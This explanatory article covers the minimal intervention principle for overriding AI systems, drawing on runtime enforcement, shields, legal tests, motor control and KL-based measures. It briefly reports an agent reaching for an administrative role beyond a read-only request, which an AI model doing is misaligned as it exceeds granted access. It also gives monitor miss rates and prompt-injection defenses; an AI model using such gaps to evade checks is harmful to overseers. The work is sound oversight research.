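# Minimal intervention in overriding AI behavior

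## What it means to override an AI system

An override is any change that an overseer makes to what an AI system would otherwise say or do. The overseer may be a person who clicks "deny", a program that checks every step, or the company that runs the system. Overrides are routine. For example, a chatbot's provider may hand a sensitive conversation to a different model, or a filter may stop a coding assistant from deleting a shared folder. Under a common design rule, the minimal intervention principle, an override should change the system's behavior no more than the override's purpose requires.

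### Proposing, checking, committing

In most overrides, the AI system proposes an output or an action, and an overseer checks it before anything takes effect. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a theoretical paper on AI agents (systems that act through software tools instead of only producing text), uses the example of an assistant that sends email and moves money for its user. The assistant must never email personal information to anyone outside an approved list, transfer more than a fixed sum to one recipient in a day, or send anything once the user has withdrawn access. A gate between the assistant and the outside world can allow a proposed action, block it or substitute another, and whatever passes through is the committed action. Suppose the daily cap is $500 and the assistant has already sent a landlord $450 that day. If it proposes sending another $100, the gate can block the transfer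 or reduce it to $50. It has to do this before the money is sent, because the transfer can't be reversed.

An agent's policy is its way of choosing what to do in each situation. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article, gives the example of a delivery drone that learns by trial and error to reach its destination without collisions; its policy determines whether it flies north or east from a given position. (Security researchers also use "policy" for the rule that an overseer enforces.) In a large language model, the policy is stored in billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can read it like a list of instructions. While the model processes a text, it also computes temporary numbers, called activations, and each word it produces depends on them. An overseer with access to the activations can therefore change an answer by altering them, without editing the question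 or the finished text.

Some rules are easier to check than others. Totaling a day's transfers only takes addition, but deciding whether an email contains personal information takes judgment, and Ray treats that decision as one that only a fallible judge can make. Overseers often leave such judgments to a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories such as "acceptable" and "harmful". It typically computes a score for each input and flags those above a threshold. A false positive occurs when the overseer overrides acceptable behavior, and a miss occurs when harmful behavior gets through. Lowering the threshold produces more false positives and fewer misses.

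Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI developer Anthropic, uses a check of this kind, in which a classifier examines the riskier commands before they run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a fast first stage, instructed to err toward blocking, flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones in a set drawn from real sessions. A slower second stage then reconsidered the flagged actions, which reduced false positives to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The 17% figure is rough because it comes from only 52 cases, but one would expect fewer false positives to come with more misses.

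Human overseers make the same two errors, possibly more often. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and swapped one routine permission request for a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the testers were working in a throwaway environment where carelessness had no consequences for them. Still, the gap is very wide, and people approve 97% of permission requests in ordinary use.

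### Where an override can act

The earliest place to intervene is the prompt, which is all the text the model receives, including documents and web pages as well as the user's request. Claude Code scans incoming material for planted instructions that might hijack the agent. When it finds something suspicious, it leaves the material in the prompt but adds a warning to distrust the passage and keep to what the user asked for.

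An overseer can also override a model by changing its activations. For example, a developer who has found a direction in the activations that corresponds to flattery, called a steering vector, can subtract it while the model answers. Someone who asks for an opinion of their business plan then gets a less flattering assessment. Overrides of the prompt and the activations take effect before any proposed answer exists, so to find out what one of them changed, the overseer would have to run the model again without it and compare the answers.

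After the model drafts something, the overseer can edit the text. If Ray's assistant writes to a supplier and includes a customer's home address, the gate could remove the address and send the rest.

Blocking stops the action itself. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier detected that the role exceeded the request. In Claude Code, a block also changes the agent's next prompt, which includes the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer route.

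The overseer can instead change which model answers. In 2025 OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that, whichever model the user had picked, conversations with signs of acute distress would go to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. By October, OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) described this routing as in use. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch happens message by message and that ChatGPT will name the active model when asked. Such routing is a form of fallback, which can also mean handing control to a safe backup policy, as when a drone in trouble lands.

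Last, the overseer can stop the whole run. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code halts the agent and prompts the user. If it is running unattended, it shuts the process down.

These places can't be ranked from gentle to severe. One sentence added to a prompt can redirect hours of work, while stopping an agent that has nearly finished may have almost no effect.

### Where the minimal intervention principle comes from

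The principle appears almost word for word in work on shields, components that check an agent's proposed actions and replace or forbid the unsafe ones. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the aim as preventing unsafe behavior while "restricting the agent as little as possible". Similar ideas developed in computer security, constitutional law and the study of human movement, for different reasons.

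In computer security, Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analyzed monitors that watch a program its users do not fully trust and stop it just before it breaks a rule. One example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file, which prevents the program from leaking what it has read. The monitor has to record only whether the program has read a file, and it ends the run if the program then tries to send a message. This rule forbids less than a flat ban on sending would, because the program can still send messages before it reads a file. Schneider connected rules of this sort to the older principle of least privilege, under which every user or program gets only the access its task needs.

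Schneider also warned that a monitor enforcing a stricter rule than the intended one still prevents every violation, but forbids harmless behavior too. At the extreme, a monitor that permits nothing would be perfect if judged by safety alone.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) made the missing requirement, non-interference, explicit in *Edit Automata*. They studied monitors that can stop a program, drop single actions or insert new ones. Such a monitor could satisfy any rule by discarding the program's behavior and outputting a fixed, harmless sequence instead. They therefore required both that the output obey the rule and that a run that already obeys it keep its meaning. They called the second requirement "transparency", meaning that the monitor should "operate invisibly" on compliant runs, not that anyone should be told about it. Ray applies both requirements to AI agents, where they are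 harder to meet together because a fallible classifier often cannot establish whether the next step breaks the rule.

The legal version of minimal intervention protects people. The U.S. Supreme Court gave an early statement of it in *Shelton v. Tucker* (1960), a case about an Arkansas law that made every teacher in a state-supported school or college list all the organizations they had belonged to or regularly supported in the past five years. The Court accepted that a state may look into its teachers' fitness, but a teacher's church or political party might have no bearing on that. Over four dissents, it held that the law had to be judged against "less drastic means for achieving the same basic purpose". The First Amendment Encyclopedia gives another example from 2000, when the Court struck down a federal requirement that cable operators fully scramble sexually explicit programming or show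 it only late at night. Another provision already required operators to block a channel for any subscribing parent who asked, which restricted less speech and still kept the programs from children.

Under the "same basic purpose" requirement, a milder measure counts as an alternative only if it works. By the same logic, a gentle override that fails to prevent the harm is not a less restrictive version of one that does. American courts do not always require the least restrictive means. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court majority reserved that requirement for strict scrutiny, the test for laws that target protected speech because of its content. Under the looser test for laws that burden such speech only incidentally, a law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornographic websites under the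 looser test, although the trial judge had considered filtering software on children's devices a less restrictive option. How strictly a court requires the minimum therefore depends on what the restriction burdens. These tests bind governments, not companies that filter their own chatbots, but the reasoning carries over, and it would mainly protect the interests of the user whose request the overseer blocks or alters.

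The phrase "minimal intervention principle" comes from research on movement. Todorov and Jordan's *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement* (2002) addresses why people reach the same goal reliably with movements that hardly ever repeat in detail. It proposes that the best controller corrects only the deviations that interfere with the task. In one simulation, two points started 20 centimeters apart and had to stop at the same place, which could be anywhere. The controller brought them together every time but let the meeting place vary from trial to trial. *Task‐dependent responses to muscle vibration during reaching* gives the example of someone steering a boat, who should correct for gusts and waves more vigorously in a narrow channel than on the open sea.

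The argument rests on the cost of control. Correcting a harmless deviation gains nothing. It does take effort, and because the noise in the motor system grows with the strength of the command, the correction can introduce errors of its own. Todorov and Jordan put this in mathematical form. Let *v\**(*x*) be the expected cost of completing the task from state *x* under the best possible control. A deviation is redundant if it leaves *v\** unchanged. For a broad class of systems, the best control signal is

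*u\** = −*Z*⁻¹ *B*ᵀ ∇*v\**(*x*)

where ∇*v\** is the slope of the expected cost, *B* describes how control moves the system, and *Z* combines the penalty for effort with a term for the noise that control adds. Where the slope is zero, so is the signal. Where effort is expensive, *Z* is large and even a useful correction shrinks.

Whether human bodies work this way is still open to dispute. The companion paper, *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (2002), reports supporting experiments on a range of tasks. Rácz and Valero-Cuevas (2013), in *Spatio-temporal analysis reveals active control of both task-relevant and task-irrelevant variables*, studied how a static three-fingered grasp varies over time and concluded that people also control what the task leaves free. Their objection applies to the account of human movement, not to the result about optimal controllers. For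 AI systems, the premise that corrections have drawbacks matters more. Without drawbacks, needless overrides would be pointless but harmless. In practice, overriding leads to false positives, delay, and side effects, which are changes in behavior that the override was never meant to make.

An override can be very narrow and still leave the people it affects unaware of it, though they may need to know why it happened. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with restrictions that covertly weakened its help with building advanced AI models, on what the company estimated was 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic then decided to make the restrictions visible after critics objected. Anyone who designs an override has to decide both how much it should change and who should know about it.

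## Different meanings of "as little as possible"

Suppose again that the payment assistant has sent the landlord $450 under a $500 daily cap and proposes another $100. The gate could cut the transfer to $50, block it, or freeze all transfers until midnight. All three keep the total within the cap. Cutting the transfer changes the proposed amount the least, but if the landlord only accepts the $100 in full, a $50 payment is useless and the user would probably rather hear that the payment failed. If the assistant proposes nothing more that day, the block and the freeze each override one action, but the freeze takes away far more of the assistant's options, and for longer.

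"As little as possible" can mean at least six things: never altering compliant behavior (non-interference), overriding rarely, keeping each change small, removing few options, ending the override quickly, or avoiding side effects. Papers often conflate these meanings. For instance, *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) describes non-interference as a guarantee of "the minimal necessary intervention", which sounds like a limit on every change. But the first condition in its definition only requires the enforcer to forward an event unmodified if the output would still obey the rule.

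### Leaving compliant behavior alone

Ray defines soundness and non-interference exactly. The gate judges each proposal in light of the actions that have already taken effect. A rule is the set of action sequences it permits. A finite sequence is a "bad prefix" if no later actions can bring it back within the rule, as when a day's transfers reach $550.

- A gate is sound if, whatever the system proposes, the actions that take effect never contain a bad prefix.
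- A gate is non-interfering if, whenever the full sequence of proposals obeys the rule, the committed actions equal the proposed ones at every step.

Either condition is easy to meet alone, but meeting both is difficult. Ray's second condition is stricter than the one from Ligatti and colleagues, which required only that a compliant run keep its meaning. Under Ray's version, even delaying a compliant action counts as interference.

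Some reasonable rules then become impossible to enforce. One example is the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. When the assistant proposes a payment, the gate has to decide immediately, because nobody can recall the money later. If the gate allows the payment and no confirmation ever comes, the assistant has broken the rule. If the gate blocks the payment, it has interfered with an assistant that may have been about to confirm. The gate can't distinguish these cases at that point, so no gate can be both sound and non-interfering. Substitution doesn't help either, because replacing the payment with something else alters a compliant run, and replacing it with an equivalent payment brings back the original problem.

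The rule causes trouble because it has no bad prefixes. However long a payment has gone unconfirmed, the confirmation could still arrive. Ray proves that a gate can meet both conditions only if every violation of the rule happens at a definite step that the gate can recognize. The daily cap qualifies because one particular transfer crosses it. The monitors of Ligatti and colleagues can enforce the payment rule by holding each payment until its confirmation arrives and then releasing both, but this assumes that a late payment is as good as a prompt one. A designer could also change the rule to require confirmation first. A gate can enforce the new rule, but the new rule forbids paying before confirmation, which the original allowed.

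*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, gives an even simpler example. A system repeatedly chooses between actions *a* and *b*, and must choose *a* at least once. Any shield that guarantees this has to force *a* at some point. Some system would have chosen *b* up to and including that point and *a* immediately afterwards, complying without help. A shield that waits longer would not interfere with that system, but it would interfere with a slower one. There is therefore no least interfering shield for this rule, although many shields enforce it.

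A fallible classifier will sometimes interfere anyway, so Ray also uses a graded version of the second condition, the false positive rate.

### What happens to behavior that breaks the rule

Non-interference protects good behavior but doesn't limit what an overseer may do to bad behavior, which is the reason for having an overseer. Bielova and Massacci (2012) criticized the whole theory of runtime enforcement on these grounds, arguing that soundness and non-interference together cannot distinguish a monitor that makes a small correction from one that throws away the entire run.

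Bielova and Massacci came across the gap while trying to reproduce a textbook result. Their paper *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?* (2008) takes a toy market from Ligatti and colleagues, in which customers must pay for the apples they take. It compares the monitor drawn for that example with the monitor that the accompanying theorem constructs for the same rule. When a customer paid for one apple and took it, both monitors let the purchase through. In a second case, a customer takes one apple without paying, browses, pays for two apples and takes two. Bielova and Massacci expected a warning in place of the stolen apple, followed by the browsing and the valid purchase. Both monitors also prevented the theft, but the drawn monitor produced only the warning and the purchase, without the browsing. The theorem's monitor produced nothing at all, because it only releases the longest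 stretch from the start that obeys the rule.

Ray's gate has less freedom to do this. It decides from the actions already committed, and a blocked action isn't recorded among them, so the gate can't respond to a violation by blocking the compliant proposal that comes next. But the two conditions don't determine what the gate substitutes for a bad action. It could replace the excess $100 transfer with a $50 one or with a harmless email to a stranger, and satisfy both conditions. *Towards Responsible AI* proves a similar result for shields that replace actions. When the shield has complete information about a finite system, a least interfering shield exists, but it is unique only in which proposals it overrides, and any replacement that keeps the system safe counts as minimal.

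*A Modular Pipeline for Optimal Enforcement of Security Properties at Runtime* (Taleb, Hallé and Khoury, 2023) gives another example of an absurd but valid correction. A program that must eventually close every file it opens handles several files properly, then leaves the last one open. The obvious fix is to close that file, but the monitor could also delete all the earlier, correct pairs of open and close actions, or substitute an unrelated sequence.

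Researchers have tried to close the gap in several ways. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) strengthens non-interference to cover systems that sometimes misbehave, requiring the enforcer to preserve every run that doesn't violate the rule. This leaves open how to correct the violating runs. Some of the work that Taleb and colleagues review restricts which edits a monitor may make, while other work ranks the possible corrections or gives each edit a penalty. Their own design generates every permitted modification of the bad sequence, discards those that still break the rule, and picks the best of the rest according to a ranking that the user supplies. I find it useful to separate the rule from the ranking because the rule alone can't determine which correction is smallest.

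### Counting overrides, options and time

The simplest way to rank interventions is by how many actions they change. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) examines a past run of decisions with a disappointing outcome and looks for changes that would have improved it. Its minimal intervention is the one that changes the fewest actions while reaching a target reward even in the worst case it considers. The algorithm tracks how many changes are still allowed and finds the smallest limit that still allows the target to be reached.

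A count of overrides is easy to compute and explain, but it treats a trivial correction and a drastic one alike. *Towards Responsible AI* lists this uniform weighting as a drawback of its own definition. A count also mixes needed overrides with needless ones. In Ray's experiments with an agent under attack, one gate blocked 78% of the agent's calls. Successful attacks fell from 4.7% of episodes to 0.4%, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A lighter gate blocked 12% of calls and left task completion at 24.3%, but attacks still succeeded in 3.2% of episodes, a reduction that could be due to chance. Since the lighter gate may barely prevent attacks, it is doubtful that it achieves the same result with less intervention.

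Counting the options a shield removes gives different answers from counting its overrides. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) distinguishes a pre-shield, which disables actions before the system chooses, from a post-shield, which waits for a proposal and replaces it if necessary. Both can be built from a "maximally permissive" strategy when one exists. Such a strategy permits every action from which the system can still guarantee safety, which is what "least restrictive" means in this literature. If a pre-shield also disables a safe action that the system never takes, the number of overrides stays the same, but the shield is no longer least restrictive. This matters if the system later learns to use that action, or if somebody attaches the shield to a different system.

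Least privilege, the rule of granting only the access a task needs, minimizes what a system can do, whereas a least restrictive shield minimizes the restrictions on it. Under least privilege, an assistant whose task is to read a calendar would get no access to email. A least restrictive shield would leave email available and intervene only when a particular message had to be stopped. Least privilege seems safer when the overseer doubts it can spot a harmful action in time.

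An intervention can also be measured by how long it lasts, and keeping it short can conflict with keeping each change small. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer et al., 2015) gives the example of a traffic light controller at a crossing between a highway and a farm road. Two of the rules are that the roads must never both have green, and that both must be red for a moment before green passes from one to the other. Suppose the farm road has green and the faulty controller now outputs green for both. The shield can keep the farm road green and turn the highway red, which changes one light, or it can turn both red, which changes two.

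Which correction is smaller depends on what the controller does next. If it gives green to the farm road alone, changing one light was the better choice. If it gives green to the highway alone, a shield that kept the farm road green has to override the controller again, because green can't pass directly from one road to the other, while a shield that turned both lights red can let the new output through. So the smaller correction at the first step can lead to a longer override.

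Bloem and colleagues handle the problem by tracking both possibilities until later outputs settle which one fits the controller's behavior. They also limit duration, allowing the shield to deviate for at most *k* consecutive steps after a violation. If a second violation occurs during that recovery, the shield enters a fail-safe mode in which it enforces the rules but no longer minimizes its deviations. Later work kept the requirement deliberately flexible. In *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (2019), a shield should deviate only if necessary and as infrequently as possible, and should ideally end each period of deviation soon. The paper combines these three of the six measures under the single name "minimum deviation".

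### Measuring the size of a change

For a transfer, size can be a number of dollars, and for a robot's movement the distance to the nearest safe action. Language models need something else, because a model usually draws its answer at random from many possible ones. An override changes the probabilities of those answers, and a common way to measure the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If *p*(*y*) is the original probability of answer *y* and *q*(*y*) its probability after the override, then

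KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σ *q*(*y*) ln [*q*(*y*) / *p*(*y*)]

where the sum runs over all answers that *q* can produce. The result is in units called nats. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the override favors answers that the original model would rarely have given.

Suppose the override must remove every unsafe answer. What is the smallest change that does this? Write P(safe) for the probability that the original model answers safely, and *p*ₛ for the original distribution conditioned on safety, which means deleting the unsafe answers and scaling up the rest until they sum to one. For every safe answer, *p*(*y*) = P(safe) × *p*ₛ(*y*). Substituting this into the formula gives, for any *q* that produces only safe answers,

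KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = −ln P(safe) + KL(*q* ‖ *p*ₛ)

The first term is the same for every such override. The second can't be negative and is zero only if *q* equals *p*ₛ. The smallest change is therefore to condition on safety, and the size of that change is −ln P(safe). Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, call the conditioned distribution the "gold model" and point out that a simple way to sample from it is to draw answers from the original model until one passes the check. *ThinkSafe* (2026) proves the same identity and uses it to choose safe training examples that stay close to what a model already writes.

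Suppose the model responds to a prompt with a useful answer 70% of the time, a weaker but safe answer 18%, a refusal 2% and an unsafe answer 10%, and that the check is perfect.

| Override | Useful | Weaker but safe | Refusal | Unsafe | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Redraw unsafe answers | 0.778 | 0.200 | 0.022 | 0 | 0.105 |
| Replace unsafe answers with a refusal | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.215 |
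| Always refuse | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3.91 |

Redrawing gives a KL divergence from the original distribution of −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats. Replacing unsafe answers with a refusal gives 0.12 × ln(0.12/0.02), or 0.215, because only the refusal has become more likely. About 0.105 of that is unavoidable if every answer must be safe, and the other 0.110 comes from the choice of replacement. Always refusing gives ln(1/0.02), or 3.91.

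Redrawing and replacing with a refusal both override 10% of answers and leave every safe answer alone, so neither the number of overrides nor non-interference distinguishes them. Some measures of the size of the change don't either. Total variation distance, which adds up how much probability has moved from some answers to others, is 0.10 for both. KL divergence does distinguish them, because it increases more for a sixfold increase in a rare answer than for a slight increase in every safe answer.

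KL measures departure from what the model tends to do, not harm to the user, so it is a good guide only where those tendencies are worth keeping. Replacing unsafe answers with refusals gives a high KL in this example only because the model seldom refuses. If it refused 70% of the time and gave a useful answer 2% of the time, replacing unsafe answers with refusals would give a KL of 0.107 nats, while replacing them with useful answers would give 0.215.

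Conditioning on safety is also harder than the table suggests. Redrawing is slow when safe answers are rare, since the average number of draws is 1/P(safe). Deleting unsafe words as the model writes avoids redrawing but gives a different distribution. Suppose half of a model's answers begin by agreeing to a request, four fifths of those turn unsafe, and the other half decline. Conditioning on safety leaves one answer in six agreeing, and the result diverges from the original model by 0.51 nats. A filter that removes unsafe continuations only when they come up still leaves half of the answers agreeing, and the divergence is 0.80 nats. Kim and colleagues prove that if P does not equal NP, a standard assumption in computer science, there are cases in which no efficient word-by-word generator reproduces the conditioned distribution exactly.

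*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) accepts a word-by-word approximation. For each candidate token (a word or piece of one), a classifier estimates the probability that the finished answer will be safe. The method removes tokens whose estimate falls below a threshold *c* and scales up the probabilities of the rest, which is the smallest KL change that removes those tokens at that step. The paper contrasts this with a popular method that raises or lowers the probability of every token according to its safety score, so it also alters answers that were going to be safe.

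Their filter is not perfectly non-interfering, because an answer can look risky halfway through and still end safely. But they can bound how often this happens. For a single prompt to which the model answers safely with probability *p*, the share of safe answers that the filter alters is at most

[*c* / (1 − *c*)] × [(1 − *p*) / *p*]

With *p* at 0.9, a threshold of 0.5 alters at most 11% of safe answers, and a threshold of 0.2 at most 2.8%. The bound assumes the estimates are exact. Since real classifiers make errors, Einbinder and colleagues also describe a way to set the threshold using a separate collection of answers known to be safe.

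### A one-word edit that reverses an answer

None of these measures deals well with very small edits that matter a great deal. Suppose a patient asks whether two medicines are safe together, and the model drafts "You can take these together." An overseer changes "can" to "cannot". This is a single, brief override of one word. If the combination is dangerous, the edit needed to reverse the answer, and one that preserved more of the original meaning would have failed. If the combination is harmless, the same one-word edit is a false positive that misinforms the patient.

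KL doesn't help much, because it depends on the probabilities of the two sentences and not on what they mean. If those are the only possible answers and the model would have written "can" 99% of the time, always forcing "cannot" gives a KL of 4.6 nats. If the model was evenly split, the KL is 0.69 nats. The difference reflects how strongly the model favored "can", which may be the wrong answer.

*Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) addresses a related problem in which the right answer is available. A language model reports the verdict of a solver, a program that settles formal questions by calculation, but sometimes reports the opposite. Better prompting and a monitor reduced these flipped verdicts, but only the paper's enforcer removed the rest, by working out the verdict from the solver's output and reporting that instead. Such a correction may change very few words,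 but it should completely reverse the conclusion.

Such an edit is acceptable because it has few side effects, and most of the other measures are arguably stand-ins for side effects. Bloem and colleagues want small deviations because a controller may have good properties that nobody wrote into the rules. Einbinder and colleagues similarly argue that any change to an answer may damage its helpfulness, coherence or style, which the safety score doesn't measure. An overseer can't list everything worth preserving, so it preserves as much of the original behavior as it can.

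An overseer can sometimes limit side effects more directly. *LabCompiler* (2026), a system that prepares laboratory protocols for people and machines to carry out, repairs the defects it has diagnosed and keeps the unaffected experimental information. It avoids adding steps, quantities or assumptions that the protocol doesn't support, and it leaves ambiguities that the evidence can't resolve. Limiting the length of edits would offer little protection here, because changing 5 milliliters to 50 adds only one character but could ruin the experiment.

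*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, takes the purpose of an override into account when comparing interventions. At a dangerous point in a task, it can compare responses such as a warning, a narrower scope, a request for approval and a block. It records whether each one prevented the harm, how much of the task survived and how much of a burden the intervention imposed, then selects the least burdensome one that prevents the harm. Someone still has to judge, say, how the burden of a short delay compares with that of an abandoned task. For the question about medicines, an overseer unsure of the facts might do best to withhold the answer and ask a pharmacist, which changes much more than one word.

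## Shields and safety filters that replace unsafe actions

An overseer can delay a doubtful answer about medicines until a pharmacist has checked it, but it can't pause a moving car. By the time the car's next action would cause a crash, braking may be too late. A shield for such a system therefore has to block some actions that are harmless in themselves but lead to situations where no later action can prevent harm. To find those actions, the shield needs a model of what could happen next, and much of its interference comes from that model's uncertainty.

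### Building a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, showed how to compute such a shield for an agent that learns by trial and error. In one example, a controller opens and closes the valve that fills a 100-liter hot-water tank, and it has to learn to do this with little energy. Up to 1 liter per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 liters per second flow in while the valve is open.

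The designer first writes a safety specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold now, next or always. For a tank controlled by a valve, the specification requires that the tank never run dry or overflow, and that the valve keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. It leaves energy use to the agent.

The designer then supplies an abstraction, a simplified model that covers everything the environment might do that matters for safety. For the tank, the abstraction divides the water level into 100 one-liter bands and describes how the level can change under each valve setting. The designer doesn't need to know how likely each change is, or how the heater's energy use depends on the level.

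A program combines the specification and the abstraction into a game between two players. One player, the environment, picks any change in the water level that the abstraction allows. The other picks the valve setting and loses as soon as a rule is broken. The 100 water levels and six possible recent histories of the valve give 600 states. Two more states, one for a broken rule and one for behavior outside the abstraction, bring the total to 602.

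*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains how the program solves the game backwards. The program marks the states that break a rule, then marks every state from which the environment can force the game into a marked state, whatever the agent does. It repeats this until it finds no more states to mark. The unmarked states are the winning region, from which the agent can stay safe forever. The shield permits an action only if every outcome the abstraction allows is in the winning region.

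For the tank, this means the shield prevents the valve from opening above 93 liters, because an open valve has to stay open for three seconds, and in that time up to 6 liters could flow in while nothing flows out. Near the bottom, closing the valve at 3 liters could drain the tank before the valve is allowed to open again, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4 liters. Neither of the forbidden actions would do any immediate harm.

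Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shields are least restrictive, a condition they call "minimum interference". For any action the shield forbids, they construct an environment that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, but in which the action creates a risk that no later choice can remove. A shield that allowed the action would therefore fail in at least one environment it was supposed to cover.

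The proof shows that the shield is minimal relative to the abstraction, which may include worse cases than can actually occur. If the real inflow never exceeded 1 liter per second, opening the valve at 95 liters would be harmless, but the shield would still block it. A designer who knows less about the environment has to allow for more possibilities, so the shield blocks more actions.

### Masking and replacement

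A pre-shield works by masking, which means hiding the unsafe actions from the agent, and a post-shield works by replacement.

Masking lets the agent choose whichever remaining action it considers best. A replacement shield chooses the substitute action itself, and in the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues it may choose any safe action. Suppose a delivery robot proposes going north into a wall, and both east and west are safe. If the goal is to the east, a masked robot would probably go east, but a replacement shield might send it west every time.

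Masking only works if the agent can take a list of permitted actions as input, whereas a replacement shield can be attached to an agent that has finished training and has no information about the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues also describe a compromise in which the agent submits a ranking of actions. The shield uses the highest-ranked safe action and substitutes another only if every ranked action is unsafe.

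They tested their shields in several small simulations. A later version of the paper by Alshiekh and colleagues added the game Pac-Man.

| Test | What the shield had to prevent | Time to compute | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9×9 grid | Crashes, and more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s | No violations |
| Robot on a 15×9 grid | Crashes into walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 s | No violations |
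| Car driving around a block | Crashes into walls | 2 s | No crashes; the unshielded car still crashed at the end of training |
| Hot-water tank | Overflow, running dry, rapid switching | Under 1 s | Best policy found sooner than without it |
| Seaquest, a submarine game | Running out of oxygen, surfacing needlessly | Not given | No violations, and similar scores |
| Pac-Man on an 18×5 grid | Collisions with a ghost | Under 7 s | Game cleared from the first episode |

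The choice of replacement mattered on the 15×9 grid, where the robot found the best route only when it submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty for the ones the shield rejected. Shielded agents learned faster in most of the tests.

These tests gave the shields favorable conditions. The grid shields used exact models of their environments, and the Seaquest shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator, while the agent received only the screen image. The tests therefore show that the method works when the shield has accurate information, but not how well it works when the shield's model is wrong.

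### Projecting to the nearest safe action

Masking suits an agent with a short list of options. A drone's velocity can take infinitely many values, so a safety filter (another name for a shield, more common in control engineering) often uses projection instead, which replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one.

The simplest case has one linear constraint. Let *u*₀ be the proposed action, written as a list of numbers, and call an action *u* safe if *a*ᵀ*u* ≤ *b*, where *a* gives the direction in which actions become more dangerous and *b* sets the limit. The filter returns the safe *u* that minimizes the distance ‖*u* − *u*₀‖.

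If *u*₀ is safe, the answer is *u*₀ itself. Otherwise, the shortest way back to the limit runs straight against *a*, because moving sideways adds distance without reducing the danger. Setting *u* = *u*₀ − *ta* and solving *a*ᵀ*u* = *b* gives *t* = (*a*ᵀ*u*₀ − *b*) / ‖*a*‖². Both cases fit in one formula:

*u\** = *u*₀ − [max(0, *a*ᵀ*u*₀ − *b*) / ‖*a*‖²] *a*

Suppose a drone's proposed velocity is 5 m/s due east, or *u*₀ = (5, 0), and a wall is 2 meters away to the northeast, in the direction *a* = (0.6, 0.8). The filter limits the drone's speed toward the wall to half the remaining distance per second, so *b* is 1 m/s. At the proposed velocity, the drone would approach the wall at 0.6 × 5 = 3 m/s, which is 2 m/s too fast. The formula subtracts 2*a* and gives (3.8, −1.6), so the drone veers south of east. This changes the velocity by 2 m/s, whereas stopping the drone would change it by 5 m/s.

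The limit in this example tightens as the drone nears the wall, so the filter slows the drone long before it gets there. Engineers call this kind of rule a control barrier function. It assumes that the drone can carry out the correction. If the motors are too weak to change course in time, the drone may be unable to take the nearest safe action that the filter calculates.

Which safe action is "nearest" also depends on how the designer measures distance. For a car, the filter has to compare changes in steering angle with changes in braking, and there is no natural way to convert one into the other. The filter will mostly brake if the designer weights steering changes heavily, and mostly swerve if the designer weights braking changes heavily.

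### The least restrictive filter

Projection keeps each correction small, whereas another tradition in control engineering tries to intervene as late as possible. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, extended this approach from vehicles to AI systems that interact with people. In one of their examples, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food in a microwave. Seemingly harmless advice to take a bowl could lead the child to choose a metal one. A filter that looked ahead would change the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

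Their filter has three parts. A fallback policy tries only to avoid disaster and ignores the task. A monitor estimates whether the fallback could still keep the system safe after the proposed action. A switching rule then decides what to commit:

- If the monitor predicts that the fallback would still work afterwards, commit the proposed action.
- Otherwise, commit the fallback's action now.

Bajcsy and Fisac prove that such a filter never lets the system enter a failure state, however badly the underlying AI behaves, provided that the fallback could keep the system safe at the start. If the fallback can keep the system safe at one step, it can also do so at the next, because the filter either permits an action that leaves the system in a state where the fallback still works or uses the fallback itself.

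The guarantee depends on an accurate monitor and on people behaving within the range the designer allowed for. It also covers only failures the AI system can recognize. Bajcsy and Fisac point out that a chatbot may not detect the psychological harm done by a racist remark.

Any fallback will do for the guarantee, but a poor one makes the filter more restrictive. If the fallback can rescue the system from only a few situations, the filter has to keep the system close to those situations. The least restrictive filter therefore needs the best possible fallback. Let ℓ(*z*) be the safety margin in state *z*, which is negative when the system has failed. Bajcsy and Fisac define the value of a starting state *z*₀ as

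*V*(*z*₀) = max over AI policies of [min over human behavior of (min over time of ℓ(*zₜ*))]

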